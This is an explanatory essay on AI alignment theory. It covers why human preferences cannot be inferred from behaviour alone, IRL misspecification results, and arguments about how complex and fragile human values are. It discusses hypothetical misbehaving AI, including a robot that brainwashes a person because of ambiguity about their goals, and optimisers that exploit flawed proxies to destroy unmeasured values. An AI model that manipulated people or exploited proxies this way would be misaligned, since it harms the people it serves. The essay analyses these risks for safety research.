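People can often tell what someone is trying to do even when that person fails, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorems apply to human observers too. If people agree about one another's goals, they must share normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and they can't have learned these from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be.

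*preferences as an instinctive stance* compares this habit with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent in order to predict it. If we instead want to satisfy a person's preferences, accurate predictions don't show that we have identified those preferences correctly, since all five readings of the dieter predict equally well.

A weak assumption may be enough to exclude the absurd readings. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, we can immediately reject the anti-greedy reading and most negated readings. However, we would have to apply this assumption to a person's whole life. Applied only to the dieter's evenings at the table, it would favour the negated reading, because the dieter gets 5 each time, while tossing a coin would give 6.5 on average. We need more detailed assumptions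 to distinguish between the readings that a friend might seriously consider, such as that the dieter has a weak will, or that the dieter loves cake and is only being polite about dieting. The theorems show that a machine needs some normative assumptions, but they don't show how many.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and training a model to infer rewards from behaviour, without an explicit planner. This approach instead assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes on the training tasks as they do elsewhere.

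Human intuitions can also fail to settle what an agent wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that repeatedly presses one of two buttons and switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a third button, X. One could say that the agent wants to press the first button and X overrides that wish, that it wants to press the second and X frees it to do so, or that X changes what it wants. For a person, these would correspond to brainwashing, liberation and a change of mind.

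Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that a robot able to influence people could exploit this ambiguity. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that a person it has brainwashed keeps their old goals, and assigns a 1% chance that they have adopted the new ones. The robot chooses the new goals, so it can make them very easy to satisfy. If leaving the person alone is worth 0.300, and brainwashing them is worth 0.298 by the old goals and 1 by the new ones, the expected value of brainwashing is $0.99 \times 0.298 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.305$. This is more than 0.300, so the robot would brainwash them even though it thinks this is very probably against their wishes.

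### Brains, speech and evolution

The theorems are about policies, so they leave open whether other evidence would help. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss Alice, a poker player deciding whether to call or fold against Bob. She may want his money or want to flatter him by letting him win. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. If she wants money and judges by her cards, she should call. If she wants Bob to win and judges by his confidence, she should also call. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it uses her cards or Bob's manner, and whether it has her call when she expects to win or to lose.

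That works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent. This looks easy in a program with a variable named "probability of winning", but neurons have no labels. Steven Byrnes raised the same issue in a comment on a post by Armstrong, asking whether a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

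Still, knowledge of the brain could reduce how much we have to assume. If we required the planner to correspond to a real process in the dieter's head, a greedy planner with an enormous table of rewards would be hard to defend. This requirement is itself a normative assumption, but it is short and covers many cases.

What the dieter says helps less than it seems, because the policy already includes everything the dieter would say. "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is one more action for the decomposition to explain, and the indifferent planner accounts for it as well as it accounts for the eating. We treat the sentence as better evidence because we assume that people mostly know and report what they want, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the behaviour.

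Evolutionary history might supply an outside standard of rationality. Some researchers explain biases as good uses of limited computing power in the environments where our ancestors lived. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this could in theory show which planners to expect, but they say it seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution. By that standard, the dieter might be wrong to resist sugar.

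### The easy goal inference problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. His "easy" problem gives the machine unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and he thinks research in cognitive science might show that the question was not well defined.

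Machine learning normally improves a model by making it more accurate, but Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a model of their errors, so that it can discard their mistakes and keep the rest of their behaviour. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimised for doesn't help either, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

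He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains. They may be adequate for driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. A reader replied that when a preference is unclear, an AI could protect the person's ability to choose for themselves. That might be a good policy, but it relies on its own normative assumption, that people value having the choice.

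Rohin Shah included Christiano's essay in *Value Learning*, a series of posts from 2018 and 2019 about giving an AI the correct utility function. In his introduction to the essay, Shah writes that understanding human biases seems very hard even with infinite data. Because of this difficulty, later posts in the series examine whether the arguments for building an AI around a utility function are sound.

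### How wrong the assumed planner can be

An observer might accept all this and simply assume a planner that is roughly right. Whether that is good enough depends on how errors in the planner affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an observer who assumes one planner, $f$, when the person actually uses another, $g$. The observer settles on a reward $R_h$ that would explain the behaviour if the assumption were correct:

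$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. Skalse and Abate ask when $R_h$ is guaranteed to have the same best policies as $R^*$.

If the observer assumes perfect rationality, any kind of error by the person can mislead the inference. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will still identify the best policies whenever the person gives every action some chance and, in every state, chooses the best actions most often, even if the pattern of their other choices is quite different from what the formula predicts. This helps in many applications, but the noisy dieter who takes the slice on 73% of evenings fails the condition, since declining it is worth more to them.

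The inferred reward may also need to rank all policies correctly, because a robot can't always carry out the best one. With the noisy model, the ranking is guaranteed to stay correct despite only one kind of error, a wrong value of the rationality parameter $\beta$. With Cao and colleagues' version, the only such error is a wrong weight on the bonus for random choices.

Under both standards, the observer also has to know the person's discount factor and the transition probabilities exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that small errors in either can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. If actions have some effect on what happens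 next, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. The same is true of the transition probabilities. The dieter who wrongly believes that the friend bakes without sugar could cause an error of this kind, because the observer would be using different probabilities from the dieter.

The noisy agent in the two-state world shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer assumes the agent's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.9. One reward that fits the behaviour perfectly then gives about 891 for going from A to B, −110 for staying in B, −1,000 for going back, and 0 for staying in A. These are large shaping terms that cancel at a discount factor of 0.89 but not at 0.9. For a robot that optimised this reward with the correct factor, a trip to B and back would be worth about −9, so it would stay in A forever and lose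 the entire value of about 5.26.

The observer needn't choose such an extreme reward. If they also assume, correctly, that staying is worth 0 in both states, they infer rewards of about 0.95 for going from A to B and 0.05 for going back, and the robot keeps moving as it should. The theorem therefore bears more on what an observer can guarantee than on typical errors. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but it is difficult to choose a restriction that excludes the extreme rewards without excluding the true one.

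Skalse and Abate also prove that under any planner that varies continuously with the reward, including both noisy models, two people can behave almost identically and have very different rewards. Someone who accepts cake on 50.1% of evenings is hard to tell from someone who accepts it on 49.9%, though at $\beta = 1$ the first slightly likes cake and the second slightly dislikes it. Confusing them would do little harm, since neither cares much, but their measure of the distance between rewards doesn't depend on how strong a preference is. Some errors that are large by this measure may therefore matter less than their size suggests.

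Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues (2020) found cases where a mistake about which options a person had was catastrophic for the inferred reward. For example, an observer who wrongly thinks the friend's table also had fruit will overestimate how much the dieter likes cake. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's whole model of the world as unknown. It examines which actions the agent might take in changed conditions, given everything its past behaviour leaves uncertain, rather than trying to recover one reward.

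Villin and colleagues extend their work on transferable rewards and obtain a more encouraging result. They no longer assume that the demonstrator is exactly noisily rational for the true reward, only that some reward close to it explains the behaviour. The inferred reward then transfers to new conditions about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does. The result covers people whose mistakes resemble a slight change in what they want, but not the weak-willed dieter.

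## Arguments about how complex human values are

If human goals are hard to infer from behaviour, a programmer might try to write them down by hand instead. Whether this is feasible depends on how long the description must be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has argued since the 2000s that no short description can capture them. The most precise statement of his view is *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas.

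Suppose an AI can't learn anything more about people once its programmers finish it. According to the thesis, its goal would have to contain a large amount of information, in the Kolmogorov sense, for the AI to act acceptably, so any simple goal proposed as sufficient is almost certainly wrong. The entry also puts this as "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences", where "non-meta" excludes indirect instructions, such as telling the AI to find out what people want.

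For a description to count under the thesis, people must also be able to find and use it. In theory, a very short program could re-run evolution until a species much like humanity appeared, and then read off its values, so the strict Kolmogorov complexity of human values might be tiny. But running that program would take an impossible amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species along the way, so Arbital doesn't count it.

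People sometimes confuse complexity of value with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an extremely intelligent AI can pursue almost any goal, such as making paperclips. If that is true, an AI won't share human values by default. Complexity of value is the further claim that human values are harder to write down than a goal such as making diamonds, which makes this lack of shared values more than a minor obstacle.

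### Evolution and the number of human drives

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting human values to be complex is the way human motives evolved. *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why natural selection didn't produce animals that care only about leaving copies of their genes, even though it favours genes only for the copies they leave. An animal can't work out that eating fat now will get it through the winter and let it breed in spring, but it will eat fat if its genes make fat taste good. When our ancestors later became able to plan, planning for the rewards they already had required a much smaller change to their brains than rebuilding them around a single goal. As a result, people want sweet food, sex, status, knowledge and music for their own sake, and they willingly use contraception even though it means leaving fewer copies of their genes.

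This is a good reason to expect several independent goals, but it doesn't establish how many there are or how much information each one takes to describe. A dozen crude drives and a general ability to learn could produce a wide variety of wants.

Arbital supports the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom and adventure. One could try to shorten it by arguing that some items are only means to others, for example that people want freedom because it makes them happy. Arbital tests such arguments by asking what a very powerful agent would do if it cared only about happiness. A weak agent might well give people more freedom, but a powerful one could produce more happiness by making many brains and setting them to maximum happiness.

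Attempts to define the right kind of happiness have a similar problem. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After its designers object, it suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The designers reply that the person's friends should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each answer adds information that was missing from the earlier ones.

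However, Frankena's whole list takes fewer than eighty words of English. It can be this short because readers already know what friendship and beauty are. If $V$ stands for human values and $M$ for a model of the world that an AI already has, then

$$K(V) \le K(M) + K(V \mid M) + c$$

where $K(V \mid M)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $V$ when given $M$. This can be small even if $K(V)$ is very large. An AI that already has the concept of friendship needs only a pointer to it.

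Arbital also argues that values, like a record of coin tosses, are unlikely to have a much shorter description, because there are far fewer short programs than long files. It puts the chance of shortening a random 1,000-byte file to 990 bytes at less than 1 in 1,024. This bound is correct but far too loose, because 1 in 1,024 is the chance of saving ten bits, and the chance of saving ten bytes is about 1 in $10^{24}$. The argument's weakness is that human values are not a random file, and even data that looks random can have a short description. For example, a short program can print the first thousand digits of pi.

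If values have no simple core, good behaviour on familiar problems is weak evidence of good behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Natural selection shaped human reasoning for problems like finding fruit, but people later used it to discover general relativity. According to Arbital, this was possible because reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. An AI that had learned to act well in many moral cases might have no comparable core to apply to new cases.

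### Proposals for a single goal

Many philosophers have thought that there is a core. Hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. They can accept that Frankena's list describes what people want, since hedonism is a theory about what is good. They can also draw support from Yudkowsky's account of evolution. If we value freedom and knowledge because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce, we may have little reason to trust the feeling that they matter apart from their effects on pleasure. Our reaction to brains fixed at maximum happiness may be especially unreliable, because nothing in our experience resembles them.

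Arbital concedes that nobody can definitively establish the complexity thesis without first settling what makes a value judgement correct. But hedonism is not easy to write as a short program, because the program would have to recognise pleasure in any physical system, including the tiny learning programs, and nobody knows how to write such a test. An AI that pursued only pleasure would also override much of what people say they want, so hedonism doesn't tell a programmer how to build a machine that serves people's wishes.

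A commenter on a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky suggested that the many human values are implementation details serving one goal, and not the real target. The commenter compared them to the chess computer Deep Blue, saying that it judged positions with an evaluation function of 8,000 parts, but that an engineer who knew only that the aim was to win at chess could discard them all and build an equally capable machine.

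Another commenter replied that this would be wrong if Deep Blue had feelings. If it enjoyed acting on those 8,000 parts whether or not it won, it would care about the parts and not about its programmers' aim. A Deep Blue that loved its queen would refuse to sacrifice it, even to force checkmate. Similarly, people don't give up contraception when they learn that sex evolved for reproduction.

The first commenter also acknowledged that knowing the aim would not be enough to work out the exact parts. Many different evaluation functions can win at chess, so describing a particular one takes more information than "win at chess". Likewise, even a complete account of natural selection would not determine which of many possible sets of drives people have. The commenter's point is stronger for values that people would give up on reflection. Another participant considered the taste for salt and sugar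 an accident of history and was willing to have it changed. If people would discard many of their values, the remaining list could be much shorter.

### The size of the genome

If evolution gave people their values, DNA limits how complex those values can be. The first complete sequence of a human genome, which the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published in 2022, has about 3.055 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries at most two bits:

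$$3.055 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bits} \approx 6.1 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits} \approx 764 \text{ million bytes}$$

Most of the information in the human genome has nothing to do with values, since the genome also encodes organs such as the liver. *Thou Art Godshatter* puts the share of genes common to humans and chimpanzees at 95%. If the two genomes therefore differ by 5%, about 38 million bytes encode all the innate differences between the species, including differences in their values.

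These limits rule out endlessly complicated innate values but are compatible with Yudkowsky's thesis. A page of computer code holds roughly 3,000 bytes, so 38 million bytes would fill more than 12,000 pages.

The calculation leaves out everything that people learn. Newborns blink, but they don't want money or fear death in the abstract. Genes may provide the beginnings of these desires and fears, but much of the rest comes from language, upbringing and culture, and that information isn't in DNA. A full description of what adults value would have to include some of this learned information, and more to cover the differences between people.

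A programmer also could not copy human values directly from a genome, because a genome produces a person with values only through a cell, a womb and years of growth. To extract those values, a computer would have to simulate a person developing in a realistic environment, which raises the same practical and moral objections as re-running evolution.

### Short indirect instructions

A programmer could instead tell the AI to get the information about human values from people. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's own, coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The complexity thesis allows for this short description because it is a "meta" solution. In the notation above, it is an attempt to make $K(V \mid M)$ small by including people in $M$.

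The sentence is hard to turn into a program. The program would have to identify what people want now, which can't be inferred from behaviour without normative assumptions. It would also need a standard for what counts as thinking better. Two people who hear the same arguments in a different order may reach different conclusions, and the program would need a rule for choosing between those conclusions. In the 2010s Arbital's writers thought an indirect rule was plausibly much simpler than a direct description of values, but as of 2017 they knew of no formal proposal that had survived criticism.

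A commenter on Arbital's entry doubted that the complexity of values matters much in practice. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted nothing but as many diamonds as possible, we wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one definition of a diamond, and we would still want an AI that could ask questions and accept correction. Yudkowsky replied that complexity also affects modest tasks. Someone who asks an AI to paint all the cars pink doesn't want galaxies full of pink cars, and ruling out such results requires more information about what people want.

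### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March, showed that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had claimed. He separated three tasks: getting an AI to understand human values, obtaining an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, and making an AI care about that function. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to fail at the first, but argued that its researchers had presented the other two as hard.

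His evidence included an essay by Yudkowsky about wishing for one's mother to be out of a burning building, a wish that could be granted by throwing her out. He also cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic portrayal of AI.

GPT-4 doesn't usually misunderstand requests in this way. Barnett claimed that it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that anyone could get its judgements just by asking. He concluded that complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn values rather than have programmers write them in.

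If an AI understood its programmers only after it had become too powerful to correct, they couldn't use that understanding to help write its goal. But GPT-4 could follow everyday moral reasoning while it was still far weaker than people in many other respects. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, granted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language so early.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting a goal into the AI's preferences rather than just into its model of the world, and that complexity matters because a complicated goal is harder to instil than a simple one. Bensinger asked how, specifically, better language ability would help. One critic suggested making AI systems reason in text that people can read, but Bensinger doubted that this solved a major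 part of the problem.

Soares also objected to Barnett's standard for judging outcomes. GPT-4 may know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but Soares argued that an AI needs a goal that remains good when a superintelligence pursues it as far as it can, and answers to everyday dilemmas don't provide one. Even people can't state such a goal directly. A powerful AI could also construct outcomes that only look good to people, and a function that reproduced human approval would rate them highly. Soares thought that indirect instructions were probably the right approach, but that small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could lead to very different futures.

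One participant observed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett mostly meant what people say when asked. The MIRI researchers meant what people would conclude after much more thought and argument, which GPT-4 couldn't reproduce. The participant wasn't sure the second idea was coherent. Barnett replied that the first was enough for an AI that performs limited tasks, and that MIRI had once described even this as difficult.

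People also argued about how short a description of human values could now be. A program can include the instruction "ask GPT-4 what is good", which takes very few bits. Someone on the MIRI side replied that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short and doesn't solve alignment. Others pointed out that a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know what the AI is considering, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and have access to its plans.

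Barnett's argument is the stronger one on everyday judgement. The old examples of machines that take wishes literally don't describe GPT-4 well, and he was right to treat that as progress. His evidence is much weaker for extreme futures, because we have no record of considered human judgements about them to compare with the model's answers. GPT-4 also doesn't show that human values are simple. One commenter estimated that the model was about a thousand times the size of the genome, although OpenAI didn't disclose its size at release. Barnett said his main point was that a usable representation of human values is available, whatever its length.

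### Values and preferences

Most of these arguments assume that a single function could assign a value to every outcome. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. Concepts such as health, honesty and humour contain much more information, because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from such concepts, so a machine given only the preferences may be unable to extend them to new cases.

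It proposes a three-step model of decisions. The dieter first judges the slice of cake separately by taste, health and politeness, then tries to weigh these judgements against one another, and finally chooses. The second step can fail. In the paper's example, a person must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equally good.

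Philosophers test for this by improving one option slightly. Suppose someone offers the person £100 to stay. If staying and moving had been exactly equal in value, the money would settle the matter:

$$U(\text{stay} + £100) > U(\text{stay}) = U(\text{move})$$

If the person still has no preference, no single utility function describes them. A machine could instead keep separate scores for freedom and security, and rank option A above option B only when A is better on one score and no worse on the other.

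Alignment research rarely allows for the complexity of human values, according to Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions the assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is aligned with their values.

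These percentages may exaggerate how common it is in alignment research as a whole to use preferences and maximise a reward. Smart and colleagues collected papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training AI from human feedback, and such papers are likely to do both. The papers were also difficult to classify. Pairs of reviewers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 54% of the time on whether it treated value as one thing or many.

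If human values don't form a single scale, there is no human reward function, so we can't ask how long the shortest program for it is. We can still ask how much information it would take to describe people's evaluative concepts and the trade-offs they are willing to make. Language models may help with the concepts, since *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that they may approximate the meanings of many evaluative words by imitating human text. The trade-offs are harder to describe, because in some cases people haven't made any. A defender of utility functions could reply that a robot has to do something in every situation, so in practice it must rank the options. But when the person it serves has no ranking, the robot can often leave the decision to them.

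## Arguments and models about how fragile human values are

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that some small errors in a description of human values would lead to the loss of nearly everything valuable. He claimed that any future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". This doesn't follow just from human values taking a great deal of information to write down, since small errors in a long description might do little harm. One wrong digit makes a PIN useless but barely affects the usefulness of a telephone directory, which is far longer.

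Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except this one might work out the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want all the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend without having done either. A third might value everything humans value except conscious experience, and so make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

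Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission is this serious, but not that all of them are. A future in which nobody liked strawberries, for example, would presumably still be worth having. He gives no rule for telling the fatal omissions from the harmless ones, and he says a full defence of the thesis would draw on about three-quarters of the posts he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias.

The argument also assumes that valuable things exist only because someone who values them brings them about. If the most powerful agents don't want novelty, novelty will exist only where it happens to serve their other goals.

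### Whether any capable agent would get bored

One objection is that any capable agent should come to dislike repetition, whatever else it wants, because an agent that never tries anything new gets stuck with poor methods. Yudkowsky replies by distinguishing terminal values, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental values, which it pursues as a means to something else. Boredom may have evolved because exploring helped our ancestors survive, but people now want novelty for its own sake. *In Praise of Boredom* contrasts people with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI would explore for as long as it expected exploring to produce more paperclips, then use the best method it had found over and over.

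Suppose that this AI makes 100 paperclips a day, and that a day of research has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a method that makes 10 more a day. By spending a day on research, the AI loses 100 paperclips and gains, on average, half a paperclip for every day that remains, so the research is worth doing only if more than 200 days remain. Once the AI has made the easy discoveries, the chance of another falls and the required time grows. A person who enjoys novelty has a reason to try something new even on the last day.

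One critic answered that agents that must compete in a changing world can never stop learning, so competition would preserve something like boredom. He pointed out that parrots and dogs suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders and sea urchins, which learn much less, apparently don't. His argument is plausible as long as the competition lasts, but it doesn't apply to a single AI with no rivals, which he took to be the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

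The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly for status. Another reader replied that even these people's lives vary far more than a single level of a video game. If Hanson is right, boredom is a poor example of a value that would be fatal to leave out. But the thesis holds as long as some omissions are fatal, and consciousness seems a stronger candidate.

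### Wrong weights, omissions and wrong combinations

A small example shows why some errors matter much more than others. Suppose two goods, $a$ and $b$, share 100 units of resources, and the true value of the outcome is $a \times b$. The best split is 50 and 50, which is worth 2,500. Because the value is a product, neither good is worth anything without the other, much as Yudkowsky thinks pleasure is worth little without variety.

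A programmer who gets the weights slightly wrong might give an AI the proxy $a^{0.6}b^{0.4}$. The AI then chooses 60 and 40, which is worth 2,400, a loss of 4%. More generally, if the proxy gives $a$ a weight of $w$ and $b$ a weight of $1-w$, the AI splits the resources in those proportions, and the share of the value lost is

$$(2w-1)^2$$

Small errors in the weight therefore reduce the outcome's value only slightly. A weight of 0.51 reduces it by 0.04%, but a weight of 0.9 reduces it by 64%. If the programmer omits $b$, the AI chooses 100 and 0, and the outcome has no value.

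Now suppose that the true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$. The best split is still 50 and 50, worth about 14.1, but a split of 100 and 0 is worth 10, so the same omission reduces the value by only about 29%.

The programmer could also include both goods but combine them wrongly. Say the true value is $a \times b$ again and the proxy is $0.51a + 0.49b$. The weights are almost exactly right, but moving a unit from $b$ to $a$ always raises the proxy score, so the AI chooses $a = 100$ and $b = 0$, and the true value is zero.

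How fragile a set of values is therefore depends on the kind of error and on how the values combine. Each of Yudkowsky's three examples leaves something out of the set, and he treats the rest as having almost no value without it.

### A general model of omissions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it is ruinous to leave some of what people value out of a robot's objective. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, and each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The robot maximizes a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

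If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

This is harmless if the floor is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem therefore has two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ has to be compact for every $u$.) This tends to hold when people care less and less about each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it takes. It fails when goods trade off at a constant rate. For example, if the true value is $a+b$ and their sum cannot exceed 100, a robot could push $b$ down to −900 and $a$ up to 1,000, and the total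 would still be 100.

Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. When the first condition holds, for any level of value, however bad, there is a floor low enough that every incomplete proxy eventually brings the world down to that level or below. When the first condition doesn't hold, at least one incomplete proxy need not do so.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When a simulated system optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, true value rises at first and then falls, as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being.

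The size of the loss in this example also depends heavily on how low each attribute can fall. The best outcome gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below 0, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for diversity and well-being. The total is about 14.1, a loss of 29%, which is serious but leaves most of the value. The loss would be catastrophic only if diversity or well-being could fall far below 0 and lowering them kept freeing resources for the other attributes.

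The paper considers two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it is, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the robot would then have to know which attributes people had left out. The second is for people to revise the proxy as the robot works. This achieves nothing if the robot may wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. But if the robot never wastes resources, people can list the attributes they currently care about most, let it make a small change, and then revise the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if the changes are small enough, each one is an improvement until there are more equally important attributes than the list can hold.

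### Proxies that mention everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite Sven Neth's criticism that this model considers only proxies that omit some attribute people care about. They therefore study proxies that rise with every such attribute but may trade the attributes off differently than people do.

An agent with such a proxy will at least end up in an efficient state, in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any level of value, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome at or below that level exactly when some efficient state is at or below it. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers is efficient, so some proxy leads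 to that outcome.

The two-goods example works the same way. Every split that uses all 100 units is efficient. If the true value is $a \times b$, some of these splits are worth nothing, and maximising the additive proxy leads to one of them. If the true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, the worst split is worth 10, so maximising any proxy that rises with both goods loses at most about 29% of the achievable value.

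### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

There is a limit to the damage if a proxy's errors are small in every state. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, mentions it in a review of the debate about fragility. If the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, an agent that optimises the proxy perfectly loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per step. This is because the proxy can overrate the agent's policy by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best policy by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $V_R$ be the average true reward per step, $V_{\hat R}$ the average proxy reward, $\hat\pi$ the policy that is best by the proxy and $\pi^*$ the policy that is truly best. Then

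$$V_R(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; V_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V_{\hat R}(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V_R(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because no policy scores higher on the proxy than $\hat\pi$. In the two-goods example, an AI can lose all 2,500 only if its proxy, measured on the same scale, is wrong by at least 1,250 somewhere.

So a catastrophe requires a large error in at least one state that the agent can reach. Developers can't check every state, and the errors they miss are likely to be in unfamiliar ones. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction whose two switches have four possible settings. People rate the settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy might agree with people about the first three and give the crash a score of 1. This proxy is wrong about a quarter of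 the settings. With ten switches, the same error about one setting would affect less than 0.1% of the 1,024 settings, but an agent that optimises the proxy would still choose that one.

Cross and colleagues also prove a version for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose the developers accept a proxy only if it is almost always within some small tolerance of the true value on sampled states. However strict they make the test, some proxy will pass it and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Cross and colleagues construct such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state, so that this state gets the highest score. The test is very unlikely to sample the spike, but a powerful optimiser will find it. Turner's bound doesn't apply, because the error at the spike is as large as it can be.

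The existence of such a proxy doesn't mean that training is likely to produce it. Cross and colleagues call their construction unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy. They consider assuming that training favours simple functions, but simplicity depends on the choice of programming language, which is a familiar problem.

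*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates the risk of optimising a proxy to how common extreme errors in the proxy are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, the highest-scoring options are good, and optimising harder helps. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation stops helping and eventually makes the expected outcome worse.

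Suppose that a proxy is nearly right about almost every option but greatly overrates one in a million. An agent that picks the best of 100 options has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an overrated one. An agent that searches three million options using the same proxy has a 95% chance, and if it finds one, it will choose an overrated option that is probably worth little more than an ordinary one.

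In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that catastrophe is the normal result when a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed goal about outcomes. They attribute the danger to the agent's competence. A robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result would probably look nothing like the world people live in. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent avoids catastrophe only if its proxy contains a very large amount of information about the true reward. They also prove that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount leads to good outcomes.

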